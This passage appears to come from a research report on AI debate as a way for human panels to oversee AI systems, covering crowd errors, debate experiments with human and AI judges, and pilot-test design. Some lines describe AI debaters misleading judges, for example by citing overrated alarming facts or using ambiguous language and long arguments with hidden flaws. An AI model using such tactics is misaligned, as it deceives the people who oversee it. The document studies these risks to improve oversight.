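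In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win, as Irving and colleagues had hoped when they proposed debate.

A model that can recognise the correct answer may still fail to persuade a judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with the correct answers, it became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change for the model to learn from.

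These results suggest that the log-odds model should allow the advantage of truth to grow when both debaters improve, at least for judges who can follow the better arguments. If more skilled debaters raised jurors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the false side would need a lead of 241 Elo points, instead of 147, to bring it down to 50%. For jurors who are only 55% accurate with equally skilled debaters, the false side needs a lead of 35 points, about half the advantage that the rhetoric gave in the detective-story debates.

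## Questions on which lay people start from the wrong answer

On some questions, most lay people lean towards the same wrong answer before hearing any arguments. A panel may therefore already believe the false side when the debate starts. Even if the debaters are evenly matched, the one arguing for the true side then has the harder task, which is to change the panel's minds rather than agree with them.

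### Why ignorance alone leaves jurors at one half

Jurors who guess are right half the time, and individual jurors' biases need not change this. One juror may favour the longer answer and another the more surprising one. Such biases cancel out across the panel if they help each side equally often, but a mistake that jurors share does not.

Suppose a share *k* of jurors know the answer, a share *m* are sure of the wrong one, and the rest guess. Then

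accuracy = k + (1 − k − m)/2 = ½ + (k − m)/2

Accuracy is below one half whenever misled jurors outnumber informed ones, however many guess. If 10% of jurors know the answer, 50% believe the wrong one and 40% guess, accuracy is 30%.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, proposes that many people make the same mistake because people with similar experience draw on the same set of cues. Someone choosing between two answers recalls a few of these cues, such as facts, associations and impressions, and picks the answer that most of them support. Most people recall cues that favour Oslo over Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but when asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, many think of Sydney's size and fame and choose wrongly.

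A modest bias in the pool of cues can produce a strong bias in the answers. If 40% of the cues favour the right answer, and each juror thinks of seven and chooses the answer that most of them favour, the binomial formula gives an accuracy of 29%. Jurors who choose wrongly have an average of 4.9 cues supporting their choice, compared with 4.4 for jurors who choose correctly. Koriat argues that people feel confident when their cues agree, so on a question like this the jurors who are wrong will tend to be more confident.

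### Reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that most people never correct this first thought. According to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), more than half the students tested at Harvard, MIT and Princeton answered 10 cents, as did more than 80% at less selective universities.

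The Monty Hall problem misleads people even more reliably. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which is two times in three. In an experiment by Donald Granberg and Thad Brown (*The Monty Hall Dilemma*, 1995), only 13% of 228 people switched. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and many then keep their first pick because they would hate to give up a winning door. Some of the 87% who stayed may have thought the choice made no difference, which is also wrong.

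In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. *Due deference to denialism*, an article on why people reject scientific findings, puts the success rate at around 10%. Random choice among the 15 possible selections would succeed only 7% of the time, so 10% is not below chance on the original task. In a debate between "E and 7" and "E and 4", however, chance is 50%, and jurors who judged by their first impression would be right much less often than that.

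When most people start from the wrong answer, adding independent votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as the jury theorem predicts. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* (2021) describes a test in which people judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their premises. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it tempts people because the conclusion is true. The researchers combined the answers of online workers who had not spoken to each other. On syllogisms with a tempting wrong answer, performance fell by 0.77 standard deviations as the panel grew from one worker to 25. On a more varied reasoning test, panels drawn from the same workforce improved by 0.72 standard deviations.

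The researchers then formed panels only from people who had done well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Most of these people answered the syllogisms correctly, and larger panels did better. Most people in one population can therefore get a question wrong even though most people in another get it right.

### Widely shared factual mistakes

People also go wrong on factual questions when a usually reliable rule of thumb fails. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked 80 Israeli students whether statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" were true. People tend to picture South America directly below North America, which would put Lima west of Miami, but it lies to the east. On seven statements that exploited mistakes like this, the students were right 34% of the time, though their average confidence was about 80%.

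News coverage can mislead people in a similar way. *Factfulness* (Rosling et al., 2018) describes a survey that asked people in 14 countries how the share of humanity in extreme poverty had changed over the previous 20 years. It had almost halved, but only 7% chose that answer from three options, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Disasters and wars make the news, but slow improvements seldom do, so well-informed people can encounter as many misleading cues as anyone else.

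People easily overestimate their ability to spot these questions. Koriat chose nine geographical statements because earlier research suggested that most people would get them wrong. On two of them, more than half the students were right, and he left those two out of the analysis.

### Evidence that juries overrate

In a court case, the misleading cue may be a confession. Few jurors can imagine confessing to a serious crime they did not commit, so a confession seems close to proof. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo (*The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, 2004) collected 125 American cases in which later evidence had proved a confession false. Courts convicted 81% of the innocent defendants who went to trial.

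That figure probably exaggerates how often a false confession leads to a conviction. Researchers learn that a confession was false only if someone keeps investigating, which is more likely when an innocent person is in prison. But these trials resembled debates in that defence lawyers could attack the confession, call witnesses and explain how the police had obtained it. They usually failed to persuade the court, so having an opponent doesn't always prevent a mistake that seems like common sense.

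An AI debater could exploit the same weakness by citing a true fact that lay people overrate, such as one alarming case in a large and reassuring safety record.

### How common misleading questions are

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) offer the broadest estimate in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They asked 1,707 Americans up to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from dog breeds and national flags to logic puzzles. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each version of the experiment. On the 600 questions where people chose from a list, the most popular answer was wrong about 28% of the time.

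A convener should treat 28% as a rough upper estimate of how often most people lean the wrong way. Random guessing would have been right only a quarter of the time, which suggests about four options per question. If everyone guessed, the most popular answer would be wrong about three times in four, so some of the 28% are probably questions on which people guessed. The researchers had also removed questions that everybody or nobody could be expected to answer. But people hold debates about disputed questions, which may mislead more often than a random quiz question.

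The debate experiments give very different rates. In the study by Khan and colleagues, pooled verdicts were wrong on one or two of 47 questions about stories, while one of the four detective stories misled most jurors. A convener can't apply the rate from one kind of question to another. The British magazine The Psychologist reported that Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, responded to Koriat's findings by asking whether anyone could identify in advance the problems that mislead a crowd. He regarded this as an open question.

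### Confidence and conversation can make the error worse

Listening to the most confident jurors may not protect a panel on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat tested this in 2012 by pairing people who had worked alone and taking the more confident person's answer to each question. The questions asked which of two wiggly lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On questions that most people got right, this method scored 86%, compared with 82% for the better member of each pair. On questions that most people got wrong, the members scored 25% and 27%, and the more confident answer was right only 20% of the time. The less confident answer did best, at 32%.

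In 2015 Koriat had members of real pairs answer questions alone, then talk for as long as they liked to agree on an answer. In an experiment with 40 pairs judging lines, students working alone were right 33% of the time on questions the majority got wrong. Koriat's test statistics imply that discussion lowered this to about 28%, and lowered the corresponding figure for geographical statements from 34% to about 21%. On the other questions, discussion improved accuracy by about four percentage points for lines and nine for geographical statements.

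Average accuracy over all the questions barely changed in either experiment, going from 57.7% to 57.2% in one and from 64.4% to 66.2% in the other, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that talking made no difference. The pairs also became more confident, whether they were right or wrong. In the line experiment, the average confidence of pairs who settled on the wrong answer to a misleading question rose from 72% before they talked to 80% afterwards.

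Seeing other people's answers can have a similar effect. When Simoiu and colleagues showed people the most popular answers so far, the crowd was right on 67% of the multiple-choice questions instead of 72%. If the first three people happened to answer a question badly, the crowd did not recover.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* separates difficult questions from tricky ones, which people answer confidently and wrongly. In its experiments, people answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. A group's final performance depended heavily on how tricky the question was, and less on who took part. Most of the learning took place among people who had admitted they were undecided. A debate may similarly help jurors who know they are ignorant more than it helps those who feel sure.

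### When one good explanation wins

Discussion has the opposite effect on problems whose answer people can prove to one another. *Due deference to denialism* reports that success on Wason's task rises from around 10% to 70% when people discuss their reasons in groups. Someone who sees that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule can show the others, who can check it for themselves.

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that the two ran with Emmanuel Trouche on logical and mathematical problems. Twelve groups of 11 to 25 students worked on a problem in silence and then talked to their neighbours. A majority had the right answer in only three of the groups before the discussion, and in all 12 afterwards.

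They then repeated the test with 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in groups of up to about 200. One problem was a version of the bat and ball. In another, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. Is someone married looking at someone unmarried? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. It is tempting to answer that nobody can tell, because we aren't told whether Linda is married. On such problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's choice.

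According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* (2022), studies of group problem-solving have found that a lone member can win over a mistaken majority when everyone shares the concepts needed to follow the proof. The strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts success. Drawing on the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, Koriat says that someone must have the right answer, understand it, and be able and willing to demonstrate it. The others must know enough to recognise that the demonstration works.

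An AI debate should help by giving jurors an explanation of the right answer. If one person in ten can solve a problem, 31% of panels of 11 will contain nobody who can, whereas a capable debater arguing for the right answer will explain it every time. But the jurors still have to follow the explanation. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published a correct explanation of the Monty Hall problem, and about 10,000 readers wrote in, most of them to say she was wrong. Nearly 1,000 of the letter writers had doctorates.

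The participants in these discussion experiments also had no reason to defend an answer they had stopped believing. A debater on the false side has to keep defending its answer, and may offer a bad proof that looks as good to the jurors as the true side's proof. The results are encouraging for debates on problems that jurors can work through step by step, but they do not show that jurors will choose the right answer when a debater keeps arguing for the wrong one.

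Discussion gives some help on many questions where an answer can't be proved but can be supported by more than bare assertion. In a task about stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (2018) reports that 75% of groups found the right answer, compared with 38% of people who tried twice alone. Emissions have to fall until they match what oceans and plants remove, but a common mistake is to think that keeping emissions steady is enough. A one-sentence comparison of the atmosphere to a bathtub can explain this. *Thinking together* (2026) lists studies in which groups improved at detecting lies, forecasting political events and making medical diagnoses, all tasks that don't allow a strict proof.

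Facts that people can neither derive nor look up are the hardest case. One of Koriat's students might have known that Lima lies east of Miami, but could not have proved it without a map. AI debaters in the same position would need a source that the jurors trust, like the verified quotations in the story experiments. Without one, the jurors have to choose between two confident assertions, one of which matches what they already believe.

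### Debates about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues built their experiments around jurors' existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, bioprinted organs and images of black holes, and wrote ten questions about each. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. This choice divided them by whether their belief was right or wrong.

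Participants then chose between two specific statements, one that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the other that it had paid for exploratory research and given up. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the second more plausible. Participants stated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant. About 690 people took part, and the researchers kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

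The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the two discussion experiments, "after" means after reading the debate but before talking to anyone. The published breakdown covers 493 people.

| Experiment | People with wrong / right belief | Wrong belief: before | Wrong belief: after | Right belief: before | Right belief: after | Everyone: before | Everyone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
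| Consultancy | 32 / 48 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 45 / 47 | 20.0 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 70.2 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a related question | 48 / 41 | 31.3 | 47.9 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate before discussion with people | 50 / 77 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 66.2 | 72.7 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate before discussion with AI models | 48 / 57 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 54.3 |

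In the main debate experiment, debate corrected 19 of the 92 participants and misled four, a statistically significant overall gain (p = 0.028). Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18, yet it raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. Accuracy afterwards was 49% with consultancy and 58% with debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

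People with a wrong belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but stayed below half. The same was true in every experiment, and their best result was 48%. Rahman and colleagues found something similar with COVID-19 claims, where most judges who started with the wrong verdict kept it.

The starting figure of 20% is low compared with the other four experiments, where people with a wrong belief began between 30% and 38% on questions from the same set. Part of the 24-point gain may therefore have occurred because the starting figure was low by chance. Combining the three experiments in which people answered the same question before and after a debate gives a steadier estimate. In these, the 143 people with a wrong belief went from 28% to 44%, and the 181 with a right belief went from 65% to 70%.

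In the third experiment, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. Their final accuracy was 58%, almost the same as for people who answered the debated question, which suggests that some of them had revised their general belief as well as the specific answer. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so guessing could also explain the result.

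### Groups of three

Carro and colleagues also worked out how small panels would have voted. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had all read a debate on the same question, and counted the votes cast before any group discussion. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before they read the debate and in 62.5% afterward.

Groups in which most members had a correct belief about the technology reached the right verdict 83% of the time after the debate. Groups in which most had a wrong belief did so 42% of the time, up from 19% before it. Each figure comes from 36 groups, so the 95% interval around 42% is roughly 27% to 58%.

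Weighting each vote by the juror's confidence produced the best result in the study, 65.3%. But that is two more correct groups, 47 instead of 45, and only one of the two had a majority with a wrong belief. The gain is too small to show that weighting helps.

Confidence was somewhat informative on average. Among people who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. This agrees with Koriat's findings, because most people in this sample were right. Carro and colleagues do not report the figure separately for people with a wrong belief, for whom Koriat's work predicts that confidence would be a poor or even misleading guide. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

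Discussing the question afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, two to four participants discussed the question for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each participant talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

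### AI judges with a false belief

When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a false belief, debate often strengthened it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models may partly have been following instructions, since they were told to answer from the assigned point of view, although they were also told to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough.

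Debate can also lower a judge's accuracy from above 50% to below it. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that had received no such instruction, was right 72% of the time before the debates and 48% afterwards. None of the human groups in the table showed this pattern, but the result suggests that debate may mislead judges who are much weaker than the debaters.

Panels of AI judges gave in to the majority when they deliberated. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who had the correct answer abandoned it 17% of the time, while those who had a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 9% of the time. When the panel combined different models with different personas, the figures were 11% and 28%, so minority judges were then more likely to adopt the correct answer than to abandon it. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which mattered.

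### How much weight these results can bear

Carro and colleagues kept the two kinds of belief roughly balanced, so the overall accuracy of 58% after a debate does not apply to a question on which nearly everyone has the same false belief.

The changes within each belief group are also uncertain, because none of them, including the rise from 20% to 44%, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the three experiments combined, the 95% interval around the final 44% is about 36% to 52%, so the true figure might be slightly above one half. The researchers formed the groups of three afterwards, from people who had taken part separately or had not yet talked, so the results do not show how a panel behaves when its members know they will decide together.

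The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's website, and no subject expert checked them. If a supposedly false statement was defensible, the study may have counted some jurors as wrong when they were right. The rules also required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, so a debater on the false side sometimes had to deny that a famous aircraft such as Concorde had ever worked as its makers claimed. Such a debater might have been harder to refute if it had been free to admit the obvious and mislead jurors about the details.

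### Large improvements that leave a panel below one half

Taking the combined figures at face value, debate raises the accuracy of jurors who start with a wrong belief from 28% to 44%. If all 11 members of a panel were such jurors, and the question were equally hard for each of them, their majority would be right 6% of the time before the debate and 34% after it. The panel would be more than five times as likely to reach the right verdict, but still less likely than a single member, who would be right 44% of the time.

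Debate also raises the share of jurors who can start with the wrong belief before a panel's average accuracy falls below one half. Suppose jurors with the right belief are 65% accurate before a debate and 70% after it. Before the debate, average accuracy falls below one half once about 40% of jurors have the wrong belief. After it, that happens only once the share reaches about 77%. Debate could therefore bring a panel's average accuracy above one half on many questions where the public is divided, including some where a clear majority is mistaken.

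It would not be enough to make a panel's majority usually right on a question where 90% of people have the wrong belief. By the same figures, average accuracy would rise from 32% to 47%. An experimenter would call that a success for debate, but with 1,001 jurors the majority would still be right only about 2% of the time.

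## Testing a panel before relying on it

A convener who can't check the answer to the real question can test similar jurors on debates about questions with known answers. This pilot can show whether jurors are right less than half the time, and on which questions. Its results apply better to the real debate the more closely the practice questions, debaters and jurors match the real ones.

### Choosing practice questions

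In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list the requirements for a good test question. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the juror. The juror must be able to check some of the facts, but neither debater should have room to prove its answer outright. These requirements conflict, since a question with a well-established answer is often too easy.

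The practice questions should also resemble the real one in subject and in how people's initial answers split. The convener can measure that split by asking a separate group the real question without a debate. If 80% favour one answer, the convener still doesn't know whether it is right, so the pilot needs some questions that about 80% of people initially get right and others that about 80% initially get wrong. Accuracy on the second kind shows how well the panel would judge the real question if most people start out wrong about it.

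The practice debates should leave as much room for persuasion as the real debate will. If no document settles the real dispute, practice debaters should not be able to quote one that settles theirs.

Mistakes in the answer key distort jurors' measured accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgments on safety-related tasks and accepted only datasets with at least 90% of answers labelled correctly. If one label in ten is wrong at random, jurors who are right 70% of the time will score 66%, and jurors who are right 30% of the time will score 34%.

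### Running the debates

The pilot should use the same AI systems that will argue the real case, with the same instructions and word limits. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with unpractised debaters might find that honesty wins only because the debaters had not learned to lie well. AI models can also fail to argue fully for a false answer. Carro and colleagues made each debater stick to a general position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted into agreement. A convener should read some transcripts to check that the debater on the false side is making a serious case for it. For a harder test, that debater can write several versions of each speech and use the most persuasive.

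A rehearsal with a few jurors can expose a confusing question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the layperson believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a later debate on a different question, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side.

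Each juror should judge only one debate, because someone who judges several and learns the answers gains training that the real jurors won't have. Jurors should vote before and after the debate, state their confidence each time and explain their final vote. Any questions about rhetoric should come after the final vote, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, so that they don't prompt jurors to look for it. Voting beforehand may make jurors reluctant to change their minds. The convener can test for this by skipping the first vote for a random half of them.

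### Reporting more than the average

If two different AI systems will debate, the convener can run four versions of each practice debate, so that each system argues the true side once speaking first and once speaking second. The convener should report accuracy separately by question, by whether the juror's prior belief was right, by speaking order, and by whether the stronger debater argued the true side.

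A panel's average accuracy can hide a decline in how often it catches an AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, with and without AI help, and took the most common answer among three raters. When the AI model Claude Sonnet suggested three possible answers, the groups' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, while it rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

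Splitting the results also leaves fewer jurors in each group. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 in each of ten groups, to detect a medium-sized difference in how the formats affected people with right and wrong beliefs, and they ended up with many more. With only 20 people, a group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a convener needs a larger sample to tell whether one group is below chance.

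### How many jurors a pilot needs

Suppose the convener wants to detect that jurors are below chance on one question. A one-sided 5% test wrongly flags jurors who are exactly 50% accurate one time in 20. Power of 80% means that the test catches jurors of a given accuracy, *p*, four times out of five. The approximate number of jurors needed is

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

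| True accuracy (%) | Where the figure comes from | Jurors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | The most misleading detective story | 33 |
| 41 | Detective stories in which the true side spoke second | 190 |
| 43 | Detective stories in which only the false side used rhetoric | 310 |
| 45 | Illustration | 620 |
| 49 | Illustration | 15,500 |

A small pilot can detect a badly misleading question but not a slightly misleading one. With 33 jurors, the test would detect an accuracy of 43% less than one time in five. If the test does not show that accuracy is below 50%, that is not evidence that accuracy is above 50%.

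The same numbers apply to showing that jurors are better than chance, so 33 are enough if their true accuracy is 71%. But being better than chance may not be enough. As calculated earlier, each juror on a panel of 11 must be about 68% accurate for the majority to be right 90% of the time. If the jurors' true accuracy is 75%, the convener needs about 260 of them to show that their accuracy exceeds 68%.

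### Many jurors or many questions

A convener who tests many jurors on a few questions learns precisely how accurate people are on those questions, but little about how often other questions mislead people. Liu and colleagues had about 92 jurors per story, enough to identify one story as misleading. But four stories are too few to tell whether a quarter of all detective stories mislead people, or one in 20.

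Jurors who judge the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra vote on it adds less to an estimate of average accuracy across questions. If *m* jurors judge each question and two jurors' results on the same question have a correlation of *r*, each vote is worth 1/(1 + (m − 1)r) of an independent one. The correlation across the four detective stories was about 0.11, so the 369 votes were worth only about 34 independent votes for estimating accuracy on detective stories in general. If each vote had been on a different story, all 369 would have counted in full.

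Having a few jurors judge each of many questions gives a good estimate of average accuracy and how it varies by subject, but it can't show which questions mislead jurors. Shi and colleagues chose this design, with three jurors per question in each condition. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of the three will be wrong on about 22% of questions by chance alone, so a wrong majority doesn't prove that a question is misleading.

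A convener needs both kinds of information. One compromise is to assign 33 jurors to each of 30 questions, 990 in all. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for an expected 15 minutes, this would cost about $4,500 before bonuses and fees. If jurors were 50% accurate on every question, one or two of the 30 would fail the test by chance, so the convener should use new jurors to retest any question that fails. If none of the 30 is misleading, the true rate of misleading questions among similar ones could still be as high as about 10%.

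### Bias towards one side and the ability to tell true from false

Two panels can have the same average accuracy for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain decisions, distinguishes between a juror's bias towards one kind of answer and their ability to tell true from false.

Take the earlier example of jurors who tend to believe that products are dangerous, and are right about 80% of dangerous products and 40% of safe ones. In the theory, each debate leaves a juror with a stronger or weaker impression of danger. The juror answers "dangerous" if the impression passes a certain threshold. Let *H*, the hit rate, be the share of dangerous products that jurors call dangerous, and *F*, the false-alarm rate, the share of safe products that they call dangerous. Then

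d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. The first measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), is how well jurors can tell the two kinds of product apart. It is zero if they can't and negative if they tend to get them the wrong way round. The second, *c*, measures bias. It is zero if jurors have no bias and negative if they are biased towards "dangerous".

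| Jurors | H (%) | F (%) | Average accuracy (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards "dangerous" | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Unbiased | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Misled | 40 | 60 | 40 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Detective-story jurors | 63 | 59 | 52 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

The biased and unbiased jurors are both right 60% of the time on average. But a very large panel of biased jurors would get every safe product wrong, while a very large panel of unbiased ones would get both kinds of product right. If the biased jurors moved their threshold until *c* was zero, they would be about 62% accurate on both kinds. Clearer instructions about how much evidence to demand might achieve this. No threshold would raise the misled jurors' average accuracy to one half, because their *d′* is negative.

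For the detective stories, choosing the first speaker counts as a hit when that speaker is on the true side and a false alarm when on the false side. The jurors favoured the first speaker and could barely tell true from false, although this apparent effect of speaking order may instead be a difference between stories.

To calculate *d′* and *c*, a pilot must include both dangerous and safe products. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges usually erred by accepting a wrong solution. In one set of 982 debates, the judges accepted a wrong solution in 13.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 3.4%. An unbiased judge would also make the first kind of mistake more often if most of the solutions were wrong, so error counts alone don't establish a bias towards acceptance.

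*Can We Trust the Judge?*, an essay on modelling human bias in debate, suggests applying the theory to each claim within a debate. That could show whether the verdict was wrong and which arguments misled the jurors, but this is still only a proposal.

### Checks when nobody knows the answer

The convener can also run checks on the real question. The simplest is to give each half of the panel a different speaking order. If most jurors in each half choose the first speaker, the verdict depends on that order. Detecting a 20-point difference between the halves with 80% power takes about 100 jurors in each.

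Swapping the debaters shows whether one of them is winning through skill. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment with AI judges that randomised which advocate argued each side of a legal case, over 24,000 trials, so any preference for an advocate had to come from the advocate's arguments rather than the side argued. Suppose 75% of jurors choose an answer when debater A defends it, but only 45% do when debater B defends it. The majority changes with the debater, so the convener should not rely on either verdict. The log-odds model estimates that about 61% would choose this answer if the debaters were equally skilled. The answer could still be wrong, because a shared false belief could give it the same advantage.

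AISI proposes testing how much small changes to a debate affect the outcome. A convener could reword the question or have the debaters write their speeches again. If the verdict changes, the panel is unreliable on this question. If it doesn't, the panel may still be wrong. For example, people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably still think so regardless of who speaks first or how the convener words the question.

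A convener can sometimes detect a shared mistake by giving a random group of jurors the source documents and several hours to read them, then comparing their answers with those of the other jurors. If 70% of the informed group choose one answer and only 35% of the others do, the others may be missing something important. Choosing the informed group at random is safer than relying on people who say they know the subject, since the jurors most familiar with detective stories did worse than the rest. The comparison can still fail if the documents are misleading or both groups share the same false assumptions.

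Experts can check particular claims in the transcript, or judge a random sample of debates themselves. If they agree with the panel in all 20 debates they check, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. Experts may also disagree with each other. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that splitting a hard research question into smaller ones can still leave questions that require judgment, such as how relevant an experiment is. It also warns that treating related uncertainties as independent produces overconfidence. For example, two experts trained in the same methods may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

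### What agreement and confidence are worth

A large majority of jurors can respond to a debate in the same way and still be wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, proposes using juries to judge debates in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), but warns in the abstract that combining votes can amplify errors when jurors share the same biases.

Suppose jurors are 72% accurate on nine questions out of ten and 28% accurate on the tenth. A large panel will split about 72–28 on both kinds of question, so a majority of that size is right 90% of the time. Adding jurors doesn't change this figure because it depends on how often questions mislead them. The convener can estimate that from a pilot but not from the verdict. A unanimous vote deserves no more trust unless the pilot shows that unanimous votes are right more often.

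Confidence is an unreliable sign too. More confident jurors were right more often in an October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, but not in one by Liu and colleagues from the same month. Koriat found that confidence is a useful guide only where most people are right, which may explain the difference. A convener should therefore compare the confidence of right and wrong jurors on each practice question separately.

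Even a good confidence score may be hard to use. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups that used confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the human group's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A pilot's main weakness is that its questions have known answers and the real question doesn't. People usually know an answer because someone has found decisive evidence, and the side defending the right answer can often cite that evidence in the pilot debate. If the real question has no such evidence, jurors may do worse on it than the pilot suggests.

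Irving and Askell ask whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others, which they say must be true if people are to trust debate on questions nobody can check. They expect comparisons between debate formats to carry over better than absolute accuracy figures. If an experiment shows that one format is more reliable than another, this could remain true on harder questions even if accuracy falls under both. But a convener needs to know whether a panel will be right more than half the time, and it may not be, even under the better format.

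A convener can partly test whether results carry over to new subjects by leaving some subjects out of the first pilot. If a pilot on medicine and engineering predicts 70% accuracy, the convener can see whether jurors reach 70% on economics. Shi and colleagues used two of their eight collections only to test how well their rules worked on unfamiliar tasks. The convener could also hold debates on old disputes, using only the evidence available before the answer became known, provided the jurors haven't heard the answer and the debaters don't reveal it.

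None of this covers a debater that looks for claims the jurors will misjudge. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so, as they acknowledge, their results describe typical claims rather than the worst ones a debater could find. A panel could do well on 30 ordinary questions and fail on one that a skilled debater chose.

A failed pilot is more informative than a successful one. If jurors are right less than half the time when the true side can cite decisive evidence, they are unlikely to do better without it. Irving and Askell likewise think a negative result may be easier to believe, because they expect supervision to become harder as AI systems improve. They recommend not using AI to answer the types of questions that people judge badly. For a convener, that may mean delaying the decision or leaving it to someone else.

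### What researchers plan to study

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI training depends on human judgments whose psychology researchers have hardly examined. They identify five weaknesses:

- People's judgments are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- They can pay attention to only a limited amount of material.
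- They have limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify claims that lie beyond their expertise.

Practice questions with known answers can measure the effects of bias, inattention and lack of expertise. They are less useful for disputes about values, where there may be no agreed answer to score against.

In its research agenda, AISI proposes testing whether giving people more time improves their judgments enough to justify collecting fewer of them. AISI also notes that non-experts can judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or clarity, and asks whether AI models give similar signs. It calls for small trials to improve the design of larger studies. In earlier trials at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination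 as a remedy for ambiguity, and AISI wants to know whether new experiments with people reproduce its benefits.

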